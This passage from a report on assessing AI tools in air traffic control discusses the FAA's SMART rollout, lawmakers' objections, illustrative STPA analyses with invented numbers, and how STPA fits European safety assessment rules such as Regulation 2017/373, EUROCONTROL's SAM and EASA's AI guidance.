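The strongest objections have come from Democrats in Congress. In a letter of 9 October, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to pause SMART until it answered their questions about testing, training and oversight. They had heard from several sources that frontline staff learned of the launch only days before or not at all. They also warned that overworked people tend to rely too much on automated recommendations.

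Don Beyer of Virginia, one of the letter's leaders, had called for SMART's suspension on the day it launched. A conversation with Bedford then eased some of his worries, according to Graham (2026) in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*. He still wanted the FAA to show that SMART was safe through feedback from air traffic controllers and independently verified testing.

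On 13 October, 23 Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review SMART. *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool* (Johnsson, 2026) quotes their concern that SMART could "hallucinate safety-critical information". How realistic this danger is depends on the kind of AI. A language model that summarised weather reports could invent a closed runway, while a statistical model of traffic is more likely to give a plausible but wrong number. The FAA's contract announcement does not specify the models, and the letter of 9 October includes a question about which ones SMART uses.

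### The safety assessment that lawmakers have not seen

The lawmakers who wrote on 9 October said they had seen no safety evaluation or testing reports. They asked whether the FAA had completed and signed a Safety Risk Management Document, which records the agency's assessment of a change, and whether it had skipped any review steps to meet the launch date. *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the committee members separately asked the auditors to examine the FAA's safety risk management for SMART.

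On 24 November, two weeks after the nationwide expansion, 24 House Democrats wrote that they had still received no "substantive information" showing that the FAA had properly validated SMART. *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that they asked for a reply by 30 November.

The FAA may well have done an assessment it has not shared. It could reasonably have concluded that a planning tool with several layers of human review adds little risk. But outsiders cannot check that reasoning or tell whether the assessment considered overloaded sectors as well as software failure.

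The November letter also mentioned reports of possible retaliation against FAA employees who had questioned the pace of deployment. If those reports are true, the FAA has weakened one of its sources of feedback about the tool. Fear of punishment similarly weakened feedback in Zurich before the Überlingen collision.

### Fifty days of results

On 10 November, the FAA said that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights since its launch, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is between three and four reroutes a day, out of more than 45,000 daily US flights, and 30 hours of flying time saved in total. Starting small was sensible, but 180 reroutes provide little evidence about safety. Even if none of them caused a problem, the true rate of problems could be as high as 1 in 60 at 95% confidence.

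The ten-minute saving is also hard to interpret. Nobody can observe how long a flight would have taken on a route it did not fly, so the figure presumably relies on a forecast, perhaps SMART's own. The average covers only the rerouted flights, so it excludes any delay to other flights whose traffic they joined.

The lawmakers had understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before nationwide use, but the FAA expanded SMART after 50 days. Those 50 days fell between the summer thunderstorm season and the worst of the winter snow, so they probably included few of the days when flow planners most need help. In October, Shepardson reported that the FAA planned to use SMART first to reschedule flights cancelled because of bad weather. The published results include a count of reroutes but no figure for rescheduled flights.

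On 13 November, three days after the expansion, a communications failure led the FAA to ground flights nationwide for more than four hours. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* that officials blamed ageing equipment. The FAA ruled out SMART as a contributor because the tool does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

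That is a good reason to believe that SMART did not cause the failure, but such a failure could still affect SMART. An earlier telecommunications outage disrupted traffic in the Northeast on the day SMART launched. A circuit failed in Philadelphia, and the FAA found that a construction crew had cut the backup line. If an outage interrupts some of the 200 data streams, SMART might keep making normal-looking forecasts from old data. In their October letter, the lawmakers asked how SMART performs with degraded data, and the answer would be more informative than the finding about the ground stop.

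### The company's experience with airlines

Air Space Intelligence has a longer record with Flyways, a tool for airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. Rose (2026) reports in *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* that Alaska Airlines has used it since 2021. Flyways uses traffic, wind and weather data to predict conditions along a route and suggest better routes, and the dispatcher chooses which route to use. The company has since begun working with Delta and United.

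Alaska's managers say that dispatchers were sceptical at first but accepted the tool fairly quickly once they saw good results. That is encouraging, but their trust grew from cases in which the tool was right, so they had little practice at recognising when it is wrong. Phillip Buckendorf, chief executive of the tool's developer, says that one of the hardest parts of the change is that people who worked from static displays for 10 or 20 years must now make decisions from a predicted picture.

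Alaska says that Flyways saves tens of thousands of flying hours and about a million gallons of fuel per year. These figures are hard to reconcile, because at the FAA's ratio for SMART, about 8 gallons per minute, a million gallons corresponds to roughly 2,100 hours. The hours may be a total since 2021, or Alaska may count them differently. Both figures measure efficiency, not how often a suggestion was unsafe.

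Buckendorf calls the technology "commercially proven", which is fair for airline dispatch. But in April the FAA said that the market offered no software of the kind it needed. Scale is an important difference between the two uses. Alaska's 1,500 daily flights are about 3% of the national total, so its dispatchers can usually avoid a crowded sector without crowding another. The FAA can move enough flights to invalidate its own forecast, for example by sending 30 flights through a sector that was expected to be quiet. SMART therefore has to predict the effects of its own recommendations, and it needs data on which ones local managers refused.

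### An illustration: SMART in a control structure

The following sketch relies on the published descriptions, and its numbers are invented. It is not the FAA's own analysis.

The FAA's leadership and Air Space Intelligence are at the top of the control structure because they decide what SMART is for and when to release a new version. SMART is next, as a controlling element whose commands are recommendations. Below it are the specialists in Washington, the Command Center, the facility's managers, the air traffic controllers and the flight crews. Airline dispatchers are on a second branch because a new departure time or route also reaches the crew through the airline. The 200 data streams are the main feedback to SMART.

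The hazard to start from is that a sector receives more traffic than its air traffic controllers can safely handle.

| A recommendation to move flights | How it could overload a sector | What an analyst would ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Given when it should not be | The receiving sector has less capacity than SMART assumes | How soon does SMART learn that an air traffic controller has gone home sick? |
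| Not given when needed | Planners rely on SMART and do not notice that traffic is building up | Does an empty screen mean "no congestion" or "no data"? |
| Too late or out of order | Some flights have already left, or the Command Center has already moved others | When does a recommendation expire, and does SMART know about changes that people made without it? |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Planners cancel a reroute while the storm is still there, or keep it after the receiving sector has filled up | Who is responsible for ending it? |

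An error that affects many flights at once deserves the most attention. Suppose a sector can handle 40 flights between 17:00 and 18:00 and expects 30. SMART forecasts a storm in the neighbouring sector and recommends rerouting eight flights from there through this sector, which brings its total to 38. The storm then drifts towards this sector instead and cuts its capacity to 25. The sector now has 13 flights too many, rather than the five it would have had without the recommendation, even though each of the eight changes was reasonable given the forecast.

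Separate decisions would spread this risk. If eight dispatchers each routed one flight using an independent forecast with a 20% chance of being wrong, all eight would be wrong together about once in 400,000 cases, compared with one case in five if they all used the same forecast. The average number of badly routed flights is 1.6 either way, so a test that reports only average accuracy would not reveal the difference. Real dispatchers already share much of their weather data, so the difference is smaller in practice, and an analyst would want to know by how much.

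One requirement could limit how many flights planners may move because of a single forecast. Another could keep the last few of the eight flights at the gate until a newer forecast confirms the route. Both would lose some of the time that SMART is supposed to save, and neither helps aircraft already in the air.

SMART's recommendations pass through several human reviews, but the specialists, the Command Center and the local managers could all approve the same mistake if they work from the same forecast. The local managers have the best chance of catching it because they know things that may not be in the data, such as a trainee working the sector that evening. The published description does not include the air traffic controllers who will handle the traffic among the reviewers. The October letter asked whether these controllers can override a recommendation that their managers have accepted,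 and whether anyone records the override. Without such a record, SMART's developers could count the eight reroutes as a success even if the controllers were struggling with 38 aircraft in the sector.

Airline dispatchers could also check the new route, but at Alaska they would probably use Flyways to do it. The same company built both tools, and if both rely on the same weather forecast, Flyways will also show the route as clear.

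## STPA beside the official safety assessment methods

The lawmakers who questioned SMART wanted to see the FAA's safety assessment. Regulation (EU) 2017/373 also requires European air traffic service providers to assess a change before they make it. The regulation does not prescribe a method, so a provider could use STPA, but it would have to use the results to answer questions that regulators usually ask in terms other than STPA's.

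### What the European regulation requires

The regulation applies when a provider changes its functional system, meaning its equipment, procedures and people taken together. A learned conflict detector is such a change even if it only advises, and so is a retrained version of it. The provider must notify its competent authority, usually the national regulator, and carry out a safety assessment that covers:

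- the equipment, procedures and people that will change;
- how these interact with the rest of the system and with its surroundings;
- the whole life of the change, including the move into service;
- planned degraded modes, such as working with the detector switched off.

The provider identifies hazards, sets safety criteria, analyses the risks, reduces them where necessary, and specifies what it will monitor afterwards. It must then give a complete, documented and valid argument that the system will meet the criteria and keep meeting them. The criteria should normally ensure that the system is at least as safe as before, and a provider that accepts less must justify it.

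The regulation allows a criterion to be a numerical level of risk or another measure that relates to risk. For a conflict detector, the other measure could be the time the air traffic controller has left when the alert appears.

### EUROCONTROL's three stages

Many providers have used EUROCONTROL's Safety Assessment Methodology (SAM) for such work. EUROCONTROL developed it to satisfy an older requirement called ESARR 4, and edition 2.1 dates from 2006. SKYbrary's *EUROCONTROL Safety Assessment Methodology (SAM)* (2025) considers it still relevant although the rules have changed several times since. It has three stages:

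1. In the functional hazard assessment, analysts identify hazards, judge how severe their effects could be, and set a safety objective for each, which limits how often it may occur.
2. In the preliminary system safety assessment, they examine whether the proposed design can meet those objectives, using fault trees, event trees and a search for common causes. They then derive safety requirements.
3. In the system safety assessment, they collect evidence from tests and operation. EUROCONTROL's *System Safety Assessment* states the question as "Does the System as implemented achieve an acceptable risk?"

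Analysts judge severity by the effect on the air traffic service, the exposure to the hazard, and the chances of recovery. The requirements either prevent a hazard or make its consequences less severe. Prevention comes through the design of equipment and procedures or through staff training. EUROCONTROL's *Safety Requirements* gives detection and protection as examples of ways to make the consequences less severe.

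ESARR 4 required providers to identify "credible hazards and failure conditions", and most of the tools named for SAM's second stage start from failures, as DO-312's did. But SAM is a framework that lets analysts choose their techniques, and nothing in its three stages rules out STPA. EUROCONTROL's *Safety Techniques Survey* collected more than 500 techniques that could support SAM.

### Normal operation and the SESAR accident models

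EUROCONTROL later extended SAM with a "success approach", in which analysts have to show that a system would be acceptably safe if nothing failed. A separate "failure approach" covers what happens when something fails. The SESAR Safety Reference Material, which SESAR projects use to assess new concepts, makes the same division. This division answers part of the criticism that Leveson's group made of DO-312, because a SESAR team has to consider dangers in normal operation as well as failures.

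The success approach is not fully systematic. Mehadhebi (2015) explains that analysts look at where the risk lies today and "guess" which accident scenarios the new system could prevent when it works normally. They then turn these guesses into performance requirements. This is a sensible way to find a tool's benefits, but it is less useful for finding new dangers that a working tool might create.

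The Accident-Incident Model (AIM) provides the map of existing risk. Its 2020 release, described in *Risk framework* (Humm and Abate, 2021), has 17 templates for types of accident, such as a mid-air collision en route or a collision on a runway. Each template is a series of barriers that could stop events from developing into an accident, with precursors between them, such as a conflict that planning has not removed. Analysts calculate each barrier's failure rate from a fault tree, and each precursor has a probability.

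To assess a new tool, analysts identify the barriers it affects, describe the effect in words, and then estimate it as a percentage. Their criteria for the precursors allow for traffic growth. In an invented example, planners face 1,000 conflicts a month and leave 100 for the tactical air traffic controller. A tool that removes a fifth of those leaves 80. But conflicts increase roughly with the square of traffic, so if the tool lets 10% more aircraft into the sector, planners face 1,210 conflicts and leave about 97, which removes nearly all the safety benefit.

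SESAR bases its risk targets on severity. Each severity class has a maximum tolerable rate, which analysts divide among the hazards in that class. If the rate were 1 in 10,000 flight hours and 20 hazards shared it equally, each could occur at most once in 200,000 flight hours. Such figures look more precise than the evidence allows. Humm and Abate acknowledge that some of the model's probabilities are only estimates and others do not exist.

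### Rules for learned tools

None of these methods was written with machine learning in mind, and the European rules that would fill the gap are unfinished.

| Document | What it asks of a learned tool | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | For high-risk systems: risk management, control of data, documentation, records, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | In force since August 2024; applies to air traffic management through aviation rules |
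| EASA concept paper, issue 2 | Learning assurance, explanations, attention to human factors, and measures against remaining risk | Guidance since March 2024; not binding |
| EASA concept paper, issue 3 | The same approach, extended to Level 3 | Draft, open for comment in June 2026 |
| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | General specifications for trustworthy AI, based on the AI Act | Proposal, published in November 2025 |
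| Second EASA proposal | Application of those specifications to each area of aviation | Planned for 2026 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | A controlled process for preparing data and for training, testing and installing a model | Still a draft in late 2025 |

The AI Act affects air traffic control indirectly, by amending the EU's basic aviation law so that anyone writing rules on AI safety components must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. EASA is now writing such rules. Unmanned Airspace reports that the first proposal is generic and that a second will fit it into the regulations for each area. According to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026), the agency was still moving towards such specific requirements in September. The EU Council also approved changes to simplify some AI rules in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial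 intelligence*, 2026), but the timing for an air traffic service depends more on EASA.

As adopted in 2024, the Act defines a "safety component" as one that has a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people. A developer could argue that a sequencing tool falls outside this definition, because it exists mainly for efficiency and may make an unsafe proposal without malfunctioning. An STPA would help a regulator answer this argument, because it traces how a tool that works as specified can still contribute to a collision.

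EASA's guidance is more detailed. Under one objective, quoted by Stroeve and colleagues, the developer should decide when explanations appear, considering the urgency of the situation. For the Alicante sequencing tool, the designers turned this into a requirement that explanations of a new order appear with minimum delay. The concept paper also calls for a safety assessment that covers whatever machine learning adds, but does not specify a method.

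ED-324/ARP6983 is a joint project of EUROCAE and SAE, which write technical standards for aviation in Europe and the United States. Its first issue covers models that developers train and freeze before use. It should give regulators a common basis for judging how a team built its model. They cannot use it to judge whether an air traffic controller will have time to act on the model's output, so a provider would still need a hazard analysis of the tool in use.

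### One late alert in both methods

Suppose a provider wants to introduce a learned conflict detector that normally alerts five minutes before a loss of separation, but occasionally only one minute before.

In a functional hazard assessment, the late alert is a hazard and the loss of separation is one of its effects. In STPA, the loss of separation is the hazard, and the late alert is an unsafe control action or late feedback, depending on how the analyst has modelled the tool. STPA's unsafe control actions are therefore a better match for the hazards in the first stage of SAM than STPA's own hazards are. Copying STPA's hazards into that stage would produce one very broad hazard with hundreds of causes.

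The team next has to judge severity. With one minute left, this depends on whether the air traffic controller had already seen the conflict, how many aircraft are involved, and whether the short-term conflict alert and TCAS can still help. STPA's control structure helps with the last of these, because it shows whether the short-term alert uses the same position data as the detector. But the team still needs controllers' judgement to choose a severity class.

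The loss scenarios belong in the second stage. In one of them, an air traffic controller tells a crew to turn without entering the new heading, so the detector finds the conflict only when the turn shows up on radar. This doesn't fit naturally in a fault tree, because nothing has failed, but it does fit in the success approach. It leads to a requirement for normal operation, for example that the detector must display the heading it assumes for each aircraft. Such scenarios could also give the success approach a systematic way to look for dangers that a working tool creates, which Mehadhebi's account lacks.

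In the third stage, the provider can use the same scenario to decide what to test and record, although STPA itself provides none of the evidence. The provider could measure how long air traffic controllers take to enter a heading after speaking it, and how much time is left when each alert appears.

| STPA result | Place in the official assessment | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Control structure | Description of the system, before the first stage | Direct |
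| Hazard: aircraft lose separation | Effect of a hazard, first stage | Needs translation |
| Unsafe control action: the alert comes too late | Hazard, first stage | Needs translation |
| Scenario with a broken part, such as a failed data link | Fault tree, second stage | Direct |
| Scenario in which nothing fails, such as a heading nobody entered | Success approach, second stage | Direct in SESAR's method, awkward in a fault tree |
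| Requirement: show the assumed heading | Safety requirement, second stage | Direct, but without a target rate |
| None | Severity class, safety objective and estimate of risk | No counterpart in STPA |
| None | Proof that the finished system meets its requirements, third stage | No counterpart, though scenarios suggest tests |

### An analysis without probabilities

The main official objection to STPA is that it provides no severity class or risk estimate. Regulators and managers commonly judge risks with a matrix that combines the two measures of probability and severity. ICAO's example matrix has five levels of probability, from "extremely improbable" to "frequent", and five of severity, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". EASA's *The common European risk classification scheme* also combines severity with probability, though it is for rating reported incidents, not planned changes. An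 analyst with only an STPA of the late alert could not place the alert in either scheme.

Giving each unsafe control action the severity of the loss it could lead to does not solve the problem. STPA assumes the worst conditions outside the system, and under those conditions almost any loss of separation can end in a collision. Nearly every unsafe control action would then be rated "catastrophic", even an alert that came ten seconds late in light traffic.

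One reply is that the law requires less than the objection implies. Under Regulation 2017/373, the provider could set a criterion in minutes of warning, but it would still have to show that this measure relates to risk. A three-minute criterion, for example, would require evidence from simulator trials or records that air traffic controllers can notice the alert, check it and turn an aircraft in that time. STPA can help the provider choose what to measure, but it cannot determine the limit.

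The official methods also sometimes do without probabilities. Engineers rarely try to calculate the probability that software contains a design error. Instead, they assign the software an assurance level, which determines how rigorously they must develop and check it. The level is higher for software whose errors would have worse consequences. Stroeve and colleagues suggest such levels for people as well as software. An STPA could help engineers choose the levels by showing which parts of the system an unsafe clearance depends on.

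Leveson replies that nobody can verify such numbers before a loss. But late alerts would be common enough that their rate could be measured. If 100 of 10,000 recorded conflicts produced a late alert, the true rate would very probably be between 0.8% and 1.2%.

The most useful reply is to use STPA to find the causes and another method to estimate how often they occur. In an invented example, a provider expects 10,000 conflicts a year. The detector gives a late alert in 1% of them, and air traffic controllers working unaided fail to spot 3.6% in time. The safety objective allows both failures to occur in at most five conflicts a year. An analyst who assumes the two failures are independent multiplies their rates and expects 3.6 such conflicts a year, which is within the objective.

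The assumption may not hold in the heading scenario, because controllers are most likely both to leave a heading unentered and to overlook a conflict when they are busy. The analyst therefore separates busy periods from quiet ones.

| | Busy periods | Quiet periods | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Late alerts | 80 (4%) | 20 (0.25%) | 100 (1%) |
| Chance that the air traffic controller has not seen the conflict | 10% | 2% | 3.6% |
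| Late alert and unseen conflict | 8 | 0.4 | 8.4 |

The averages are unchanged, but the result is now 8.4 a year, so the detector misses its objective. STPA showed that the two errors share a cause, which changed the calculation and the verdict, but it did not produce any of the numbers. A careful common-cause analysis in the second stage of SAM might have found the same link if somebody had thought of the unentered heading.

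Simulation can extend this to situations too complicated for a table. In agent-based simulation, analysts write a small model of each person and machine, including how slowly or wrongly each may react, and let these models interact many thousands of times. Humm and Abate describe one such method, TOPAZ, from the Netherlands aerospace laboratory NLR. Its users build as many hazards as they can into the simulation and estimate separately how far each remaining hazard could shift the calculated risk. An STPA scenario could go into either group.

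Analysts will not be able to honestly estimate the probability of some scenarios. For example, before a conflict detector enters service, nobody knows how much less carefully air traffic controllers will look for conflicts after a year of good alerts. If analysts leave such a scenario out of the total because they have no figure, they in effect give it a probability of zero. They could instead change the design so that the scenario matters less, or calculate the risk for several assumed levels of reliance and then monitor which level occurs in service.

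### How assessors treat learned tools now

The framework that Stroeve and colleagues developed for approving automation in air traffic management gives a good picture of current European practice. They tried it on the Alicante tool. Assessors work through a cycle of seven steps: they set criteria, describe the system, list conditions that can vary, build critical scenarios, assess each scenario, combine the results, and improve the assessment where it is too uncertain. They rate up to ten areas, including safety, human factors, liability and efficiency, as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable.

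The toolbox contains 15 methods. Those for safety include hazard workshops (HAZOP), FMEA, agent-based simulation and trials with real operators. STPA appears only under future research, as an innovative approach that could be added after successful tests on AI applications. The framework's steps already partly resemble STPA. Assessors describe people and equipment together, and their scenarios include normal variation such as a slow reaction or a change of shift. An STPA could help them build those scenarios more systematically.

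The hazard workshop and a review against 95 human factors requirements reportedly took only a day each, while the simulator trials took eight people about 90 days. A full STPA would probably take longer than the workshop, but the extra days could still be worthwhile if it improved the choice of situations for the trials.

The Alicante assessment did not produce a probability of collision either. The assessors judged the tool too immature for quantitative methods, and at the later design stage they could say only that its safety was acceptable or tolerable. So for a learned tool at this stage, the lack of numbers does not distinguish STPA from the methods it would replace. The framework is also unproven, because its developers have not compared its results with any other approach's. It excludes generative AI and models that keep learning in service.

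In the SafeOPS project, an official preference for numbers determined the choice of risk model. The project studied a machine-learning tool that predicts when an arriving aircraft will break off its landing. Humm and Abate compared seven risk models against 12 criteria to choose one for assessing the tool. AIM met all 12, while STAMP failed six, including the ability to express risk in numbers.

That failure is fair, but some of the others are hard to accept. The review also found that STAMP could not deal with misleading or late predictions, or with human error in using them, although STPA's timing category and process models are meant for these problems. Humm and Abate probably reached this result because they treated STAMP mainly as a way to investigate accidents and did not assess STPA. Their choice of AIM still makes sense for a SESAR project that had to measure a change in risk, but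 it does not show whether an STPA would have found causes to add to AIM's fault trees.

An earlier Boeing study for NASA, *Safety Sufficiency for NextGen* (Xu, Ulrey et al., 2013), found the opposite weakness in established methods. It concluded that the methods then used in the United States did not let analysts fully consider how a complex system changes as it runs. Approval processes also covered aircraft, ground equipment and procedures separately. One of the study's examples was interval management on the flight deck, which the MIT team was analysing with STPA in the same year. The study recommended learning from SESAR's safety practices.

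Hayes and Skogstad (2025), in *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos*, found similar doubts about AI when they interviewed ten experts on aviation safety and AI, eight of them based in Europe. They drew up a list of 11 risks, several of which involve things an STPA can represent. One interviewee expected air traffic controllers to see the same kind of information as before without knowing where it came from, which would leave a gap in their process model of the tool. Another called the line between critical and non-critical systems naive, because pilots come to rely on attractive uncertified displays as their main source of information. A provider that classes a learned tool as merely advisory could make the same mistake if controllers come to rely on it.

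Hayes and Skogstad found that the risks missing from EASA's list were those that certification and conventional risk management are least likely to reveal. This supports adding a method that covers more than failures, but does not show that STPA is the right one. The study recorded what ten people thought might happen and did not test whether any method would have found the same risks. Some of the participants' worries about certification also concern models that change in service, which present European guidance does not cover.

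### Who would have to accept an STPA

The provider first decides which assessment method to use. Regulation 2017/373 requires it to have procedures for assessing changes, approved by its competent authority. If those procedures describe only SAM, the provider must amend them or ask permission to depart from them before it can rely on an STPA. It can run an STPA for its own information at any time.

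The authority then decides whether to review the change. It must review the change when the argument is likely to be complex or unfamiliar to the provider and the possible consequences are serious enough. A learned conflict detector assessed with a new method would almost certainly require review. The reviewers would have to recognise a poor STPA, and participants in the interagency evaluation had warned that regulators lacked the experience to do this. If the authority reviews the change, the provider needs its approval before putting the detector into service.

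Under EU rules from 2023, EASA certifies the design of ground equipment that air traffic controllers use to keep aircraft apart, so the developer of a conflict detector may have to convince EASA as well. In the United States, the FAA both runs the air traffic service and oversees it, and its safety process calls for probability estimates, which STPA does not produce.

If STPA were generally recognised, each provider would not have to argue for it alone. SAM is an example of how a method can gain such recognition. Its drafts date from the 1990s, and EUROCONTROL's *Air Navigation System Safety Assessment Methodology* (2006) dates the first complete edition to April 2004. EUROCONTROL's Safety Regulation Commission assessed SAM against ESARR 4, and national authorities could then accept it. In Kosovo, for example, CAAK's *Guidance material for the application of SAM* (2016) lists it as one acceptable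 means of compliance. EASA could give STPA similar standing by naming it in the guidance to its AI rules.

*Consolidated New Approval Method* (Bull, Latham and colleagues, 2015) proposes that applicants keep existing approval methods where they work and add new ones only where the existing methods do not fully cover a novel system. The applicant presents a hierarchy of claims, each with its evidence, and agrees on it with the authority. For the conflict detector, an STPA could support the claim that analysts have looked for dangers in normal use, while fault trees and simulation could support the claim that the remaining risk is low enough. The authority would then have to accept STPA only for the first claim.

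Retraining would make any such agreement harder to apply. One regulator told Hayes and Skogstad that developers might release new versions before anyone had assessed how the last one performed in real life. If the provider must notify the authority of each new version of a detector, the two need to agree in advance which parts of the assessment to repeat. STPA's numbered links would help them find the affected scenarios, but the provider would still have to remeasure the rates of late and missed alerts.
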